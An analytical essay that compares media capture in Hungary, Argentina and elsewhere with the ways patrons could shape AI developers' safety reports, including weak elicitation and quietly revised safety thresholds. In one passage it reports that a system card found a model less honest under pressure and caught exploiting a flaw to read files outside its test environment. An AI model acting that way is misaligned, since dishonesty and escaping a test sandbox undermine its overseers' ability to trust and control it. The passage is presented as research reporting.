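# Media capture as a model for how investors, cloud partners and governments could shape AI developers' safety reports

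## Media capture and AI safety reports: what is being compared

Media capture is the process by which news outlets that look independent come to serve the governments and businesses that regulate, fund or own them. Researchers use the idea to explain countries where nobody bans newspapers but few newspapers trouble the people in power. AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, are publishers too, since they put out long reports on what their models can do and how dangerous those models may be. They rely on investors for money and on cloud partners for computing power, and those partners often own part of the developer as well. They also need governments to grant permission and buy their products. Any of these patrons might prefer a reassuring safety report to an alarming one. The analogy raises the question of whether they could get one by the methods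 that ministers and oligarchs have used on newspapers, though the record on the press is longer than the record on AI developers.

### What counts as capture

The term "capture" comes from economics, where George Stigler's 1971 work made it familiar as a name for what happens when agencies end up favouring the industries they are supposed to police. Anya Schiffrin (2017), in the introduction to *In the Service of Power*, applies it to journalism by treating the press as a kind of regulator that supplies information other people act on. The press stops doing that job when the people it scrutinises gain control of it.

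Schiffrin takes a working definition from the political scientist Alina Mungiu-Pippidi, who describes captured media as media that have never become autonomous and do not properly inform people. They stay in an in-between state, with "vested interests, and not just the government, using them for other purposes". Schiffrin adds that the involvement of private business separates capture from the older kind of government control.

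Marius Dragomir, who directs the Media and Journalism Research Center, a think tank, defines capture more strictly. In *Media Capture in Europe* (2019), he describes it as a situation in which most or all news organisations work as part of "a government-business cartel", managing information to preserve the cartel's exclusive access to public resources.

The comparison with AI developers relies on Mungiu-Pippidi's looser definition, which requires only that a vested interest control the publisher. Dragomir's requires a joint enterprise of state and industry, which is much harder to show. The comparison also relies on the view that capture comes in degrees, as it does on Dragomir's scale, which runs from lower to higher levels of control. Dragomir notes that the economists Timothy Besley and Andrea Prat speak of capture only when all the media are captive.

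Censorship stops an article or a newspaper from appearing. Dragomir describes a crude private version in Romania. In June 2004, the local branch of the ruling party bought every copy of a national daily on sale in Cluj-Napoca to keep readers from seeing a story about its election tactics. Six years later, an official's lover tried the same thing with a local paper. A party colleague called it stupid, since the paper could simply print the article again, and half-joked that it would be better to buy the publisher. Over the following years, politicians and oligarchs across Eastern Europe bought publishers.

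Once its owner, funder or licensing body is friendly, a newspaper can keep publishing and even keep criticising, within limits. Népszava, Hungary's oldest newspaper, lived largely on government advertising under Viktor Orbán, prime minister from 2010 to 2026. According to *As State Billions Have Dried Up, Fidesz’s Media Empire Is Shrinking*, an article by the Hungarian investigative outlet Atlatszo, the government tolerated the paper's left-leaning tone, while the paper regularly left out certain subjects, such as the Orbán family. This case is instructive for safety reports because they too can contain real criticism and no false sentences, yet leave out what would hurt a patron.

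The phrase "media capture" also has a newer use, for the technology industry's influence over the news. *The Architecture of Media Capture* (Dragomir, 2026) describes a "tech-oligarchic model" taking shape in the United States, in which technology billionaires buy news organisations and dominate the platforms that carry journalism. The technology company exerts the influence in that model, whereas in the comparison with safety reports the AI developer is the one being influenced, like the captured newspaper. One company can be in both positions at once, but evidence that it distorts the news is not evidence that anyone distorts its safety reports.

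### Dragomir's four levers

From research in more than 30 countries Dragomir drew a model with four components, which work as levers on an outlet.

Governments usually start with regulation because it is the easiest to capture, since politicians already appoint most regulators and approve their budgets. A friendly regulator can hand licences and frequencies to loyal broadcasters and enforce content rules only against critical ones. Competition authorities also count as regulators here because they decide which media mergers go through.

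The second way a government can capture the media is by taking control of state outlets. Audiences may trust a public broadcaster because it belongs to the public and not to a party. A government that replaces the broadcaster's supervisory board with loyalists gains a propaganda outlet that still has the credibility of a public institution.

Government financing covers direct funding, subsidies and the advertising that ministries and state-owned companies place. Dragomir stresses that this financing gives governments influence without explicit threats. Editors see critical papers lose state advertising while supportive papers keep it, and they adjust their coverage.

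The last lever is private ownership. A businessman close to the government buys the outlet and tolerates its losses because he gets state contracts, regulatory favours or legal protection in return. This lever can be effective by itself, as it was in Turkey. The media owners there are conglomerates in construction, energy and telecommunications, where government contracts are the main source of profit. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government needed no new media law to discipline them, and in Dragomir's account the arrangement left fewer formal traces than Hungary's.

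### Hungary after 2010

Dragomir and others call Hungary the textbook case, because a single government used all four levers. Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, enough to rewrite the country's institutions without negotiating with other parties. Within months it passed a media law that set up a new regulator, the National Media and Infocommunications Authority. The authority's president, a political appointee, held wide powers over licensing, funding and content for nine years. The governing party had enough votes to nominate every member of the authority's Media Council, which enforced a vaguely worded duty of "balanced" coverage with steep fines.

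The same law allowed the government to merge public television, public radio and the national news agency into one holding, MTVA. The head of the Media Council also ran MTVA, and a purge removed most of its critical journalists.

Before 2010, most Hungarian state advertising went to foreign-owned companies with large audiences. Afterwards it shifted to Hungarian owners, many of them tied to Fidesz. By 2017 the government was the country's biggest advertiser, with a budget of €32 million, roughly twice that of the runner-up, a telecoms company. Economists can measure how far this money changed what papers printed. The case of Lajos Simicska shows that the money depended on loyalty. His media companies were among the main recipients while he was Orbán's ally, but the advertising ended abruptly after the two men fell out over money in 2015.

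Ownership of the media changed last. Businessmen close to Orbán bought one outlet after another, often with loans from state-controlled banks. One such loan paid for TV2, the second most watched television channel, in 2016. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Hungary’s media battlefield ahead of the 2026 election*, pro-government owners donated their outlets in 2018 to a single new body, the Central European Press and Media Foundation (KESMA). KESMA brought together nearly 500 outlets, including all the regional newspapers. Orbán personally intervened to exempt the merger from competition review, on the ground that it served the public interest. Control of the regulator had already made the takeover of the market easier. In 2011 the Media Council opposed a merger of two large foreign publishers, Ringier and Axel Springer, which could have produced a serious competitor.

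Orbán lost the April 2026 election, and the months since then have been close to a natural test of how much these outlets depended on state money. State advertising almost disappeared. Mediaworks, KESMA's publishing company, announced that it would close the daily tabloid Bors, turn most of its eighteen county papers into weeklies and dismiss staff, nearly two hundred by one estimate. The company blamed changing reading habits, which is partly supported by Atlatszo's figures showing that Bors fell from about 70,000 copies a day in 2015 to 13,000 in 2025. But Bors stayed open through that decline and closed only when the state money stopped, so sales were not keeping it open.

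State television changed even faster. Reuters' *Orban's media empire crumbles after Hungary election defeat* (2026) cites a study by the think tank Republikon, which found the evening news more balanced within a week of the vote, before the new prime minister, Péter Magyar, had taken office. Since the law had not yet changed, editors may have been responding to who held power more than to instructions, though they may also have been seeking favour with the next government. Formal reform has been slower and more ambiguous. Parliament reorganised the public media in June, according to Pester Lloyd's *Parlament beschließt EU-Fonds-Gesetze und Medienreform* (2026), and by November Pester Lloyd's *Ungarns Staatsmedien* (2026) described the reform as writing independence into law while centralising control.

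Events in the Czech Republic followed a different order from those in Hungary. Industrialists who had made their fortunes independently bought the leading newspapers first and then moved into politics. One of them, Andrej Babiš, became prime minister in 2017. AI developers look more like the Czech case than the Hungarian one, because they grew on private money before most governments had written any laws for them.

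### What AI developers publish

In this analogy, the safety report corresponds to the newspaper. "Safety report" is a loose name for three kinds of document and the test results that developers publish in or alongside them.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it looks for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. One of the policy's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. For this threshold, the policy lists planned protections, such as filters that block dangerous exchanges.

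The developer writes this document and can rewrite it. Anthropic issued the first version in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the largest revision, in February 2026, dropped a commitment to pause development if the required safeguards were not ready, but lowered none of the company's existing protections. Anthropic's stated reason is that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. By that account, the pressure came from rivals, not from a patron. Competitive pressure of this kind is not capture, so anyone who alleges capture has to rule it out first.

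A system card, which some developers call a model card, describes a particular model's abilities, its safeguards and the evaluations it went through (structured tests of what the model can do or how it behaves). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, is more than two hundred pages long. It covers catastrophic risks, hacking ability, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model acts on a computer by itself, and alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its makers intend. It also has chapters on the model's welfare and general capabilities. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house and brought in outside testers for others.

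The card includes bad news. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity tests. It also said that the model was less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors, and that an outside tester had caught it exploiting a flaw in its closed test environment to read files outside it. These admissions count against the crudest suspicion, that safety reports contain only good news. But they don't solve the Népszava problem, because nobody can judge an omission from the published text.

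A risk report is a broader, periodic argument by a developer about how much danger its models pose and why it considers that danger acceptable. Anthropic introduced these reports in February 2026 to cover all the models it has deployed. Under its policy, each report should weigh capabilities, threats and safeguards together and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The company publishes the reports with redactions, which may protect details of its training methods and of the organisations it works with. It says it aims to have credible outsiders review the reports.

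Developers write all three kinds of document, and many other people have to rely on them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists users, policymakers, investors and insurers among those who need to know whether the promised safeguards exist. A hospital choosing a model needs to know this, as does an insurer deciding whether to cover the hospital. Members of the public who never use the model may still bear the consequences if it fails. The paper compares the arrangement to companies "checking their own homework" and argues that outsiders can rarely establish from public information the exact conditions of a test, or whether the developer softened or withheld negative findings.

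Two of these groups of readers, investors and governments, are also patrons. They use safety reports to inform their own decisions and have the means to influence what the reports contain. Orbán's ministers did not need Hungarian newspapers to learn what they themselves were doing. By contrast, an investor who pressed for a rosy safety report might be misled by it, so at least some patrons have a reason to want the truth, if only in private.

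### Matching the levers

| Lever | In Hungary | Proposed counterpart for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Private ownership | Friendly businessmen and KESMA | Founders, investors and cloud partners |
| Government financing | State advertising | Government contracts |
| Regulation | The media authority and its Media Council | Disclosure law and licensing |
| State outlets | The public broadcaster, MTVA | Government testing institutes |

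Ownership is the closest parallel between media capture and influence over AI safety reports, though the motive differs. The typical captor Dragomir describes buys a media outlet for political ends and can tolerate losses, while an investor in an AI developer presumably wants a return and would try to influence a safety report, if at all, to protect sales or the company's value.

Government contracts resemble state advertising because officials can grant them to one firm and withhold them from another. However, a ministry that buys advertising has little reason to care how good the newspaper is, whereas a ministry that buys an AI model has to use it and so has some interest in hearing about its faults. The comparison fits regulation less well. Defenders of a free press want the state to stay out of what newspapers print, but a disclosure law is meant to influence what a safety report contains,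 and it can make the report fuller as easily as thinner. The comparison between testing institutes and state broadcasters is the weakest. A state broadcaster addresses the public in its own name, while an institute examines a product that someone else built. They are alike mainly in that a public body lends its authority to a verdict.

Showing that a patron could influence a safety report does not show that it has done so. Dragomir cautions that the same change of ownership can be capture in one political setting and an ordinary commercial deal in another. For a safety report, documented influence would mean evidence that a developer changed a passage, dropped a test or held back a finding because of a patron. Weaker evidence shows only that influence is possible. Editors who adjust without being told leave few records, so evidence may be scarce even where the influence is real, and claims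 of silent influence are very hard to refute.

The main difficulty with the comparison is that a newspaper reports on others, while a developer reports on itself. A developer has its own reasons to make its models look safe, so it can publish a flattering report even when no investor, cloud partner or government has influenced it.

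## The economics of media capture: a model and its evidence

A newspaper can win readers by printing damaging news about a minister, so a minister who wants silence has to offer the owner more than the story would earn. *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand* (Besley and Prat, 2006) describes this bargain in a small mathematical model that later economists have tested and amended. The model shows what makes silence cheap or expensive to buy, but it needs adapting for safety reports because a developer seldom gains customers by publishing bad news about its own product. Later studies also show how researchers can detect unwritten favours.

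### The bargain over silence

In the model, a politician in office is either good or bad. Voters cannot tell which at the time of the election, because the effects of many policies take years to appear. The n news outlets find nothing if the politician is good. If the politician is bad, there is some probability that they all obtain the same proof of it. Outlets can print only what they can verify, so the politician's only reason to influence them is to keep true bad news from being published. One published report is enough to inform every voter, and informed voters elect the challenger.

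The story's whole audience is worth *a* in revenue, which the outlets that publish it split equally. A single publisher would earn all of *a*, while each of ten would earn a tenth. An outlet that doesn't publish the story earns nothing from it.

The politician values staying in office at r and makes each outlet a private offer before publication. Some of the money is wasted, so the politician has to spend τ units to give an outlet one unit of benefit, where τ is the transaction cost. The benefit can be cash, but in a democracy it is more likely to be a regulatory decision that helps another of the owner's companies. τ then reflects the legal risk and the damage to the politician's reputation as well as the money.

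The result follows in a few steps. The politician will silence every outlet or none, since a single report tells voters everything and makes any payment to the other outlets pointless. Suppose, then, that the politician is trying to buy them all, and consider one outlet deciding whether to accept. It expects the others to keep quiet. If it refuses, it will be alone with the story and will earn the full a, even though it would have earned only a/n in a market where everyone published. It therefore accepts nothing worth less than a, and a benefit worth a costs the politician τa. Every other outlet is in the same position, so the total price of silence is nτa. The politician pays if that is no more than the value of office:

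nτa ≤ r, which is the same as n ≤ r/(τa).

If n is larger than r/(τa), the politician offers nothing and all the outlets publish.

If r = 100, a = 10 and τ = 2, each outlet must receive a benefit of 10, which costs the politician 20. Four outlets cost 80, so the politician buys them and stays in office. Six would cost 120, more than the 100 that the office is worth, so the story comes out. Five would cost exactly 100, so the politician could either buy them or not.

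These payments are much larger than the outlets' losses. If all four outlets published, they would share 10, or 2.5 each, yet they receive 10 each, 40 altogether, for keeping quiet. If the politician had to cover only their losses, silence would cost 20 in total, whether there were four outlets, six or sixty, because they would all share the same audience. Having more outlets protects the public in this model only because each one could break the silence by itself.

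In the formula, outlets are also harder to buy when their audiences are worth more to them, and easier to buy when the politician values office more. Besley and Prat expected τ to be lowest for state-owned media, unless they have real safeguards like the BBC's, and highest for private companies with many shareholders. Conglomerates fall in between, because a government can reward them through their other businesses. Until 2003 the car maker FIAT controlled two of Italy's three main national newspapers, and stood to gain from limits on Asian car imports, subsidies for new cars and spending on roads. Italian governments adopted all three policies at one time or another, and the two papers had a reputation for being friendly to whichever party was in power. By the same reasoning, an investor or cloud partner that already has many dealings with a developer could easily do it a favour.

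Peru is a rare case in which the actual prices are known, because Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori, kept written and videotaped records of the bribes he paid. Besley and Prat cite an analysis of those records by John McMillan and Pablo Zoido, which found that the media received about a hundred times as much as judges and politicians. McMillan and Zoido concluded that the regime regarded the media as the strongest check on its power.

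### Which outlets are worth buying

In the basic model, every outlet learns the same thing at the same moment. Besley and Prat relaxed this assumption in an extension where outlets decide how much to spend on reporting. Stories in the extension range from easy ones that any outlet can find to hard ones that take money and experienced reporters.

With the numbers above, the politician can afford to silence five outlets. If only the five best-resourced outlets can find a story, the politician pays all five and the story isn't published. If a sixth, weaker outlet finds it too, silencing all six would cost more than office is worth, so the politician pays none of them. Outlets outside the top five therefore never get a bribe, because too many others also know any story they find. Small critical outlets, however numerous, prevent the suppression only of stories that are easy enough for them to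 find.

The prospect of bribes also affects how much the outlets invest. Each of the top five is sure to receive the full a for an additional hard story, so it spends heavily on reporting, while the sixth can expect only a sixth of a. Bribes therefore help finance excellent investigative work that the public never sees.

In another extension, a government that cannot pay outlets instead promises an exclusive interview to those that drop an embarrassing story. The government spends nothing on the interviews, but each one is worth less to an outlet when more of its rivals get one too. The outlets all stay silent only if an interview is still worth more to each of them, even when every rival has one, than being the only outlet to publish the story. Capture is therefore also harder here when there are more outlets.

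A further extension lets the politician choose how much to steal. Fear of exposure reduces theft, so a very independent press may have few scandals to report. A very obedient press also reports few, so a low number of reported scandals doesn't show which kind of press a country has. A system card with little bad news is ambiguous in the same way.

The model's reassuring conclusion, that more outlets mean a freer press, depends on the assumption that one report reaches everybody. *The Price of Silence* (Trombetta and Rossignoli, 2020) drops that assumption. In its model, many voters do not follow political news, and an outlet informs only its own readers. When outlets are numerous and small, the politician can leave some of them unbribed, because they reach too few voters to change the election. The other outlets then accept smaller bribes, because an outlet that refused and published the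 story would have to share interested readers with the unbribed ones.

Adding outlets then gives the politician more of them to silence but lowers the price of silencing each one. Which effect is larger depends on how profits vary with readership. If profits rise more than proportionally with readers, the price per outlet falls so fast that the total cost of capture approaches zero as the number of outlets grows. Trombetta and Rossignoli point to Bulgaria, where most traditional media lose money and public institutions are the biggest advertisers, so governments of any party get media support.

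Their version fits Hungary better than the original model, in which a government that leaves even one informed outlet free wastes the money it spends on the others. Orbán's government paid for friendly coverage for years while critical outlets kept publishing, which makes sense only if much of the public never read the critical ones.

### Hungary: advertising that followed the owner

A government that advertises in friendly newspapers may simply want to reach their readers. To separate favours from ordinary marketing, *Media Capture through Favor Exchange* (Szeidl and Szucs, 2017) compares Hungary's 200 largest state-owned advertisers, including the national lottery and the utilities, with the 500 largest private ones. It uses monthly records of Hungarian advertising from 1994 to 2016.

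They began with two political dailies, the right-wing Magyar Nemzet, owned by Simicska, and the left-wing Népszabadság. Magyar Nemzet's share of state-owned firms' spending on the two papers rose from 21% to a peak of 71% during Orbán's first government (1998–2002). It fell back under the left, then climbed from 43% to 91% after Orbán returned in 2010. Private firms' spending followed circulation throughout.

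This pattern looks like favouritism, but state-owned firms under a right-wing government might also advertise in right-wing outlets because they want to reach those readers. To separate these explanations, Szeidl and Szucs looked for moments when an outlet's political connections changed but its audience did not.

| Event | State-owned firms' share before | State-owned firms' share after | Private firms' share |
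|---|---|---|---|
| A partner of Simicska buys the free tabloid Metropol, 2011 | 20% of print advertising | 50% | Stayed low |
| Orbán wins the 2010 election, a year after Simicska bought several billboard companies | Under 30% of billboard advertising | Up to 93% | Stayed under 30% |
| Simicska and Orbán fall out, 2015 | Over 60% of print advertising, in Simicska's two dailies | Under 20% | Unchanged |

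State-owned firms' advertising in Metropol jumped within a single month. People picked the paper up in underground stations, and the change of owner did not change who those people were. Private firms did not move their advertising there, though they would have had the same reason to do so if the paper had become a better place to advertise. The largest state-owned advertisers moved fastest. When Szeidl and Szucs weighted firms by their spending, the shift relative to private firms was between 24 and 29 percentage points in each of the first four quarters. The shift was smaller and slower for the average state-owned firm, perhaps because politicians controlled the big budgets more closely.

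Billboards help answer a different objection, that a conservative government might support conservative media out of conviction, because billboards have no editorial line. The average annual profit of Magyar Nemzet's publisher roughly tripled from 2002–09 to 2010–14, which is hard to reconcile with another explanation Szeidl and Szucs considered, that connected papers were favouring the government by giving it discounts.

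The comparison relies on private advertisers having no political motives, and some probably did. Szeidl and Szucs cite a study of Italy in which private companies shifted advertising towards outlets owned by Silvio Berlusconi while he was prime minister. If private Hungarian companies courted their government in the same way, they would also have moved advertising to Simicska's papers. That would have narrowed the gap between private and state-owned firms, so the figures would understate the favours.

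To measure what the government got in return for its advertising, Szeidl and Szucs listed corruption scandals, chose keywords for each and counted the online articles that mentioned at least one of them. They compared Magyar Nemzet with two papers that the 2015 quarrel did not affect, the left-wing Népszabadság and Magyar Hírlap, a smaller right-wing daily with no tie to Simicska. After the quarrel, the share of Magyar Nemzet's articles that covered corruption rose by 1.25 percentage points relative to Magyar Hírlap. Corruption took up only about 1.3% of Magyar Hírlap's articles in that period, so Magyar Nemzet ended up giving the subject about 70% more space. The gap between the two comparison papers hardly changed, so new scandals don't explain the rise.

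Simicska had also started insulting the prime minister in public, so he might have printed more about corruption out of anger even if the advertising had continued. The news site Origo is a cleaner case. In August 2014, while a subsidiary of a German telecoms company still owned it, Origo replaced its editor, allegedly under government pressure after the site had investigated a scandal. In January 2016 the company sold it to a business group with ties to the central bank governor, a political ally of Orbán. Szeidl and Szucs compared Origo with Index, a news site of about the same size. State-owned firms raised Origo's share of their advertising by 17 to 21 percentage points after the change of editor and by 49 to 61 points after the sale, relative to private firms and to the period before the editor changed. Origo's corruption coverage fell by 0.5 and 1.65 percentage points, respectively,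 relative to that of Index. The first fall in coverage happened while Origo still had the same owner.

Szeidl and Szucs also used their data to estimate τ, the transaction cost in Besley and Prat's model. A state-owned firm that advertises in the wrong places pays for the space and also loses customers it could have reached elsewhere. For daily newspapers in 2010–14, the misdirected advertising was worth 3.7% of the industry's value added, and the loss from misdirecting it was another 3.9%. Dividing their sum by the first figure gives a τ of about 2, close to the value in the worked example. Across markets, the estimates ran from 1.74 to 2.06. They depend on how easily advertisers can substitute one outlet for another. Under more cautious assumptions about substitution, the average waste drops from 33% of the advertising budget to between 9% and 14%, and τ drops with it.

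These figures come from the 2017 draft, in which Szeidl and Szucs considered an exchange of favours the most natural reading of the evidence. In the version published in *Econometrica*, Szeidl and Szucs (2021) gave more weight to the owners' politics. They used a structural model, a set of equations for how owners decide what to cover, to separate the effect of ideology from that of exchanged favours, and found that both mattered. They also found that targeted advertising makes media ownership more profitable for investors who support the government. State money can therefore alter the news by changing what owners print or who finds it worthwhile to own a media outlet.

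Later Hungarian evidence agrees with the earlier study but lacks the sudden events that make that study persuasive. *New Report Reveals Political Influence Skewing Financial Outcomes in Hungarian Media* (2025), from Dragomir's research centre, MJRC, examined twenty media companies and found that those close to Fidesz received an outsized share of state advertising, often regardless of audience size. *Fidesz-friendly media outlets did not necessarily need readers to attract billions* (2026), from the news site Telex, reached a similar conclusion about outlets with few readers.

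A comparable test for safety reports would need a sudden change in a patron's relationship with one developer, a count of unfavourable findings before and after the change, and a second developer that the change did not affect. The comparison would be much rougher than the Hungarian one because there are so few developers and their models differ from one release to the next.

### Argentina: front pages and government money

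The Hungarian study built on an earlier one with a simpler design. In *Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals*, Di Tella and Franceschelli (2011) followed Argentina's four main newspapers from April 1998 to December 2007. A research assistant measured how much of each front page dealt with corruption in the current national government. The count covered 101 scandals on 970 front pages. For most of the period, the figures for government advertising spending in each paper came from an Argentine civic organisation, which had obtained them by formal request.

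Newspapers gave corruption less front-page coverage in months when they received more government advertising money. An increase of one standard deviation in monthly advertising, about 260,000 pesos at 2000 values, was associated with 0.23 fewer front pages of corruption coverage that month, or 18% of a standard deviation in coverage.

Part of the raw relationship between government advertising and coverage of government scandals comes from shared politics. A left-wing government may advertise in a left-wing paper, and the paper may go easy on the government, because they have similar views and without any deal between them. Di Tella and Franceschelli allowed for this by comparing each newspaper only with itself under the same president. The estimated effect fell by more than half but remained clear, and the figure of 0.23 comes from this comparison. When they also allowed for gradual trends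 within each presidency, the effect shrank again and the statistical evidence for it weakened. Government advertising had no such relationship with coverage of scandals that didn't involve the government.

Even so, Di Tella and Franceschelli acknowledge that their study shows correlation but not causation. The government may have disliked placing its advertisements next to corruption stories. A big scandal may also have sold more papers and attracted private advertisers, leaving less space for government advertisements. The Hungarian study handles these possibilities better because it includes private advertisers for comparison and covers several abrupt changes in ownership and loyalty.

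Individual cases make the innocent explanations less plausible. In December 2002 the newspaper Río Negro reported on a bribery scandal involving the governor of Neuquén province, and the province withdrew nearly all its advertising from the paper. Argentina's Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that this had violated the paper's freedom of speech. In 2005 the national government's media secretary said that Noticias, a magazine critical of the government, would get no government advertising because of a "political decision". After the magazine sued, its editor said that private advertising had fallen by half while circulation grew. Companies that depend on the government may have withdrawn their advertising to avoid displeasing it.

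According to Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, Di Tella and Franceschelli found that coverage in the two larger papers, Clarín and La Nación, responded less to government money than coverage in the two smaller ones. This agrees with Trombetta and Rossignoli's argument that weak outlets are cheap to capture. It is harder to reconcile with Besley and Prat's extension, in which the strongest outlets are the ones worth buying. Both can be true if strong papers are expensive and governments reward them with something other than advertising. In April 2004 government advertising made up 29% of all advertising in Página 12, one of the smaller papers, and under 5% in Clarín. But the government extended the cable television licences of the group that owns Clarín by ten years, and Congress passed a law protecting the group from takeover by its foreign creditors.

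### Advertisers who sell funds and cars

Commercial advertisers have their own reasons to want favourable coverage. Reuter and Zitzewitz (2005), in *Do Ads Influence Editors*, tested whether American publications were more likely to recommend mutual funds from companies that had advertised with them, controlling for each fund's characteristics, the company's total advertising and earlier mentions of the fund. They found that the personal finance magazines Money, Kiplinger's Personal Finance and SmartMoney favoured their advertisers, but found little sign of this in the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal.

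A positive mention brought money into a fund, so advertisers gained. Readers lost little, because the recommended funds later earned about as much as those the magazines would probably have recommended without the advertising. Many funds were about equally good, so an editor could favour an advertiser without recommending a bad fund. Bias of this kind can persist because it does so little visible harm.

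In *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (2021), Beattie, Durante and colleagues studied how American newspapers covered recalls of defective cars between 2000 and 2014. Recalls make a good test because readers clearly want to know whether their car is dangerous, while the manufacturer would rather they heard less about it. Newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years. The effect was stronger for more severe defects, which readers most needed to know about and which could hurt manufacturers most.

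Newspapers that competed with other newspapers for readers showed less bias, while competition from online platforms for advertising made the bias worse. This matches the theory, since an outlet that hides news can lose readers to its rivals, and one that loses advertisers depends more on those that remain. Beattie and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that thinner coverage led to more road deaths.

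The recall study is the closest of these to the subject of safety reports, because the missing information was about dangerous products rather than politics.

### Where researchers found little capture

Not every press with powerful patrons gives in to them. Szeidl and Szucs report that Matthew Gentzkow and three co-authors found essentially no evidence that governing parties captured American newspapers between 1869 and 1928. Maria Petrova's work on the same market suggests one reason, since newspapers became more independent as private advertising grew. In the model's terms, a rise in a had made silence too expensive to buy. The New York Times and the Wall Street Journal may have resisted the mutual fund companies for a related reason, as each had a wide range of advertisers and a reputation to lose. Reuter and Zitzewitz compared only five publications, however, which is too few to settle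 that.

Cross-country evidence fits the theory but can't prove it. In a sample of 88 countries, Besley and Prat found that the head of government had been in office for an average of 12.4 years where the state owned a large share of the main newspapers, compared with 5.2 years elsewhere. Corruption was also higher where state ownership was high. But leaders who stay in power longer have more opportunity to acquire newspapers, so the influence could run in either direction.

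The basic model implies that a politician who has captured the press never loses an election because of bad conduct, since voters never hear of it. Orbán lost in 2026 with most of his media empire still in place. Voters in the model learn only from the media, but capture in Hungary was never complete, and voters could see their own finances and the state of a hospital for themselves. Transitions' *Diminishing Returns on Media Capture*, a commentary on the result, lists economic mismanagement and corruption among the causes of the defeat. It also mentions the decay that begins when a political system stops getting honest feedback, which would mean that capturing the press also harmed Orbán's own government.

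## How a safety report is made and where it can be changed

In Besley and Prat's model, newspapers receive proof of a politician's misconduct and decide only whether to print it. An AI developer also designs the tests that would produce the bad news. Its choices about what to test, and how hard, determine much of the report's content before anyone starts writing. An outsider can detect some of these choices afterwards, but many leave no trace in the published text.

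### Choosing the tests and running them

A developer begins by deciding which dangers to look for. Its safety framework names some of them, so a reader can compare the framework with the system card and notice if a promised test is missing. A reader can also find gaps by comparing the card with rival companies' reports. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine companies, reports several gaps of this kind. xAI, which makes the Grok models, gave no data on its model's ability to do AI research, and Meta left out tests of manipulation.

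A gap in a safety report is harder to notice when every company's report has it. None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the model under review. These trials measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model's help than without it. One reviewer complained that the companies don't discuss how they choose which risks to cover. And if a developer runs a test, dislikes the result and leaves it out of the report, readers have nothing to compare.

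The next decision is how much effort to put into elicitation, the testers' term for drawing out the most a model can do. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may fail a weapons test because it refuses, so the leading developers also test "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training. They also give the model scaffolding, which is software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. A developer that skips these steps gets a lower score, and readers will take that as good news. Nothing in the report would be false, since the model did fail the test.

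Readers could recognise a weak attempt only from details such as the instructions the model received and the length of answer it was allowed. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined how often published results include such details, using more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, which are standardised tests. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the outside parties had supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. The benchmarks were of every kind, so the figures describe general reporting habits, not just how tests for danger are reported. Outside parties also left out most of the settings, which suggests that much of the omission is carelessness.

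Independent results could make up for the missing details, but there are few. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time.

Even a simple score can take work to trace to its source. Reuel and colleagues cite a claim that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a well-known set of math problems. The number is actually the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a smaller selection from that set, as reported by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The claim isn't wrong, but a reader who saw only the score would not know which problems the model had solved.

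### Moving the threshold

A test result counts as alarming only if it crosses a threshold, so a developer could avoid alarm by moving the threshold without changing the result. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a threshold for models that speed up AI research. An earlier version of its framework gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. A later version mentions only substantial acceleration from "historical rates". The company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous abilities.

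Anyone with both versions can see this change, but few readers will compare them line by line. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much readers would learn from the developers' own explanations. It traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of safety frameworks by seven developers. Eight of those revisions came with an explanation, and these eight contained 392 material changes, meaning changes to what a commitment requires. For 64% of the material changes, the explanations did not make clear what had changed and in which direction. If any mention of the general kind of commitment involved is counted as enough, the explanations still missed 30%.

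Across all twelve revisions, three-quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. By the strict count, the explanations of the revisions left out 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one. Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide anything, since the writers may just be keener to describe new measures. But simple oversight would not account for unflattering changes being left out more often.

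Anthropic has published marked-up copies, which show every edit, for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, version 3.0. In its explanation of that version, the company did not identify some of the changes, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. That list would have helped outsiders judge whether the company was testing for the right things.

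Zhu discloses that Claude models, made by one of the companies under study, helped to classify the changes and ran the reliability checks, and that no second person classified the changes independently. Two other Claude models largely agreed with Zhu's final classifications of which changes were material and in which direction they went. They agreed less on whether an explanation had fully announced a change, but these disagreements moved the overall rates by only a few points. No comparable figure exists for other industries, so nobody can say whether 64% is unusually high.

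The best-known example of developers weakening their safety commitments is their retreat from promises to stop. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. OpenAI's framework now lets it adjust its requirements based on what competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI have each endorsed the option of a pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries stop at the same time under terms that outsiders can verify. One reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

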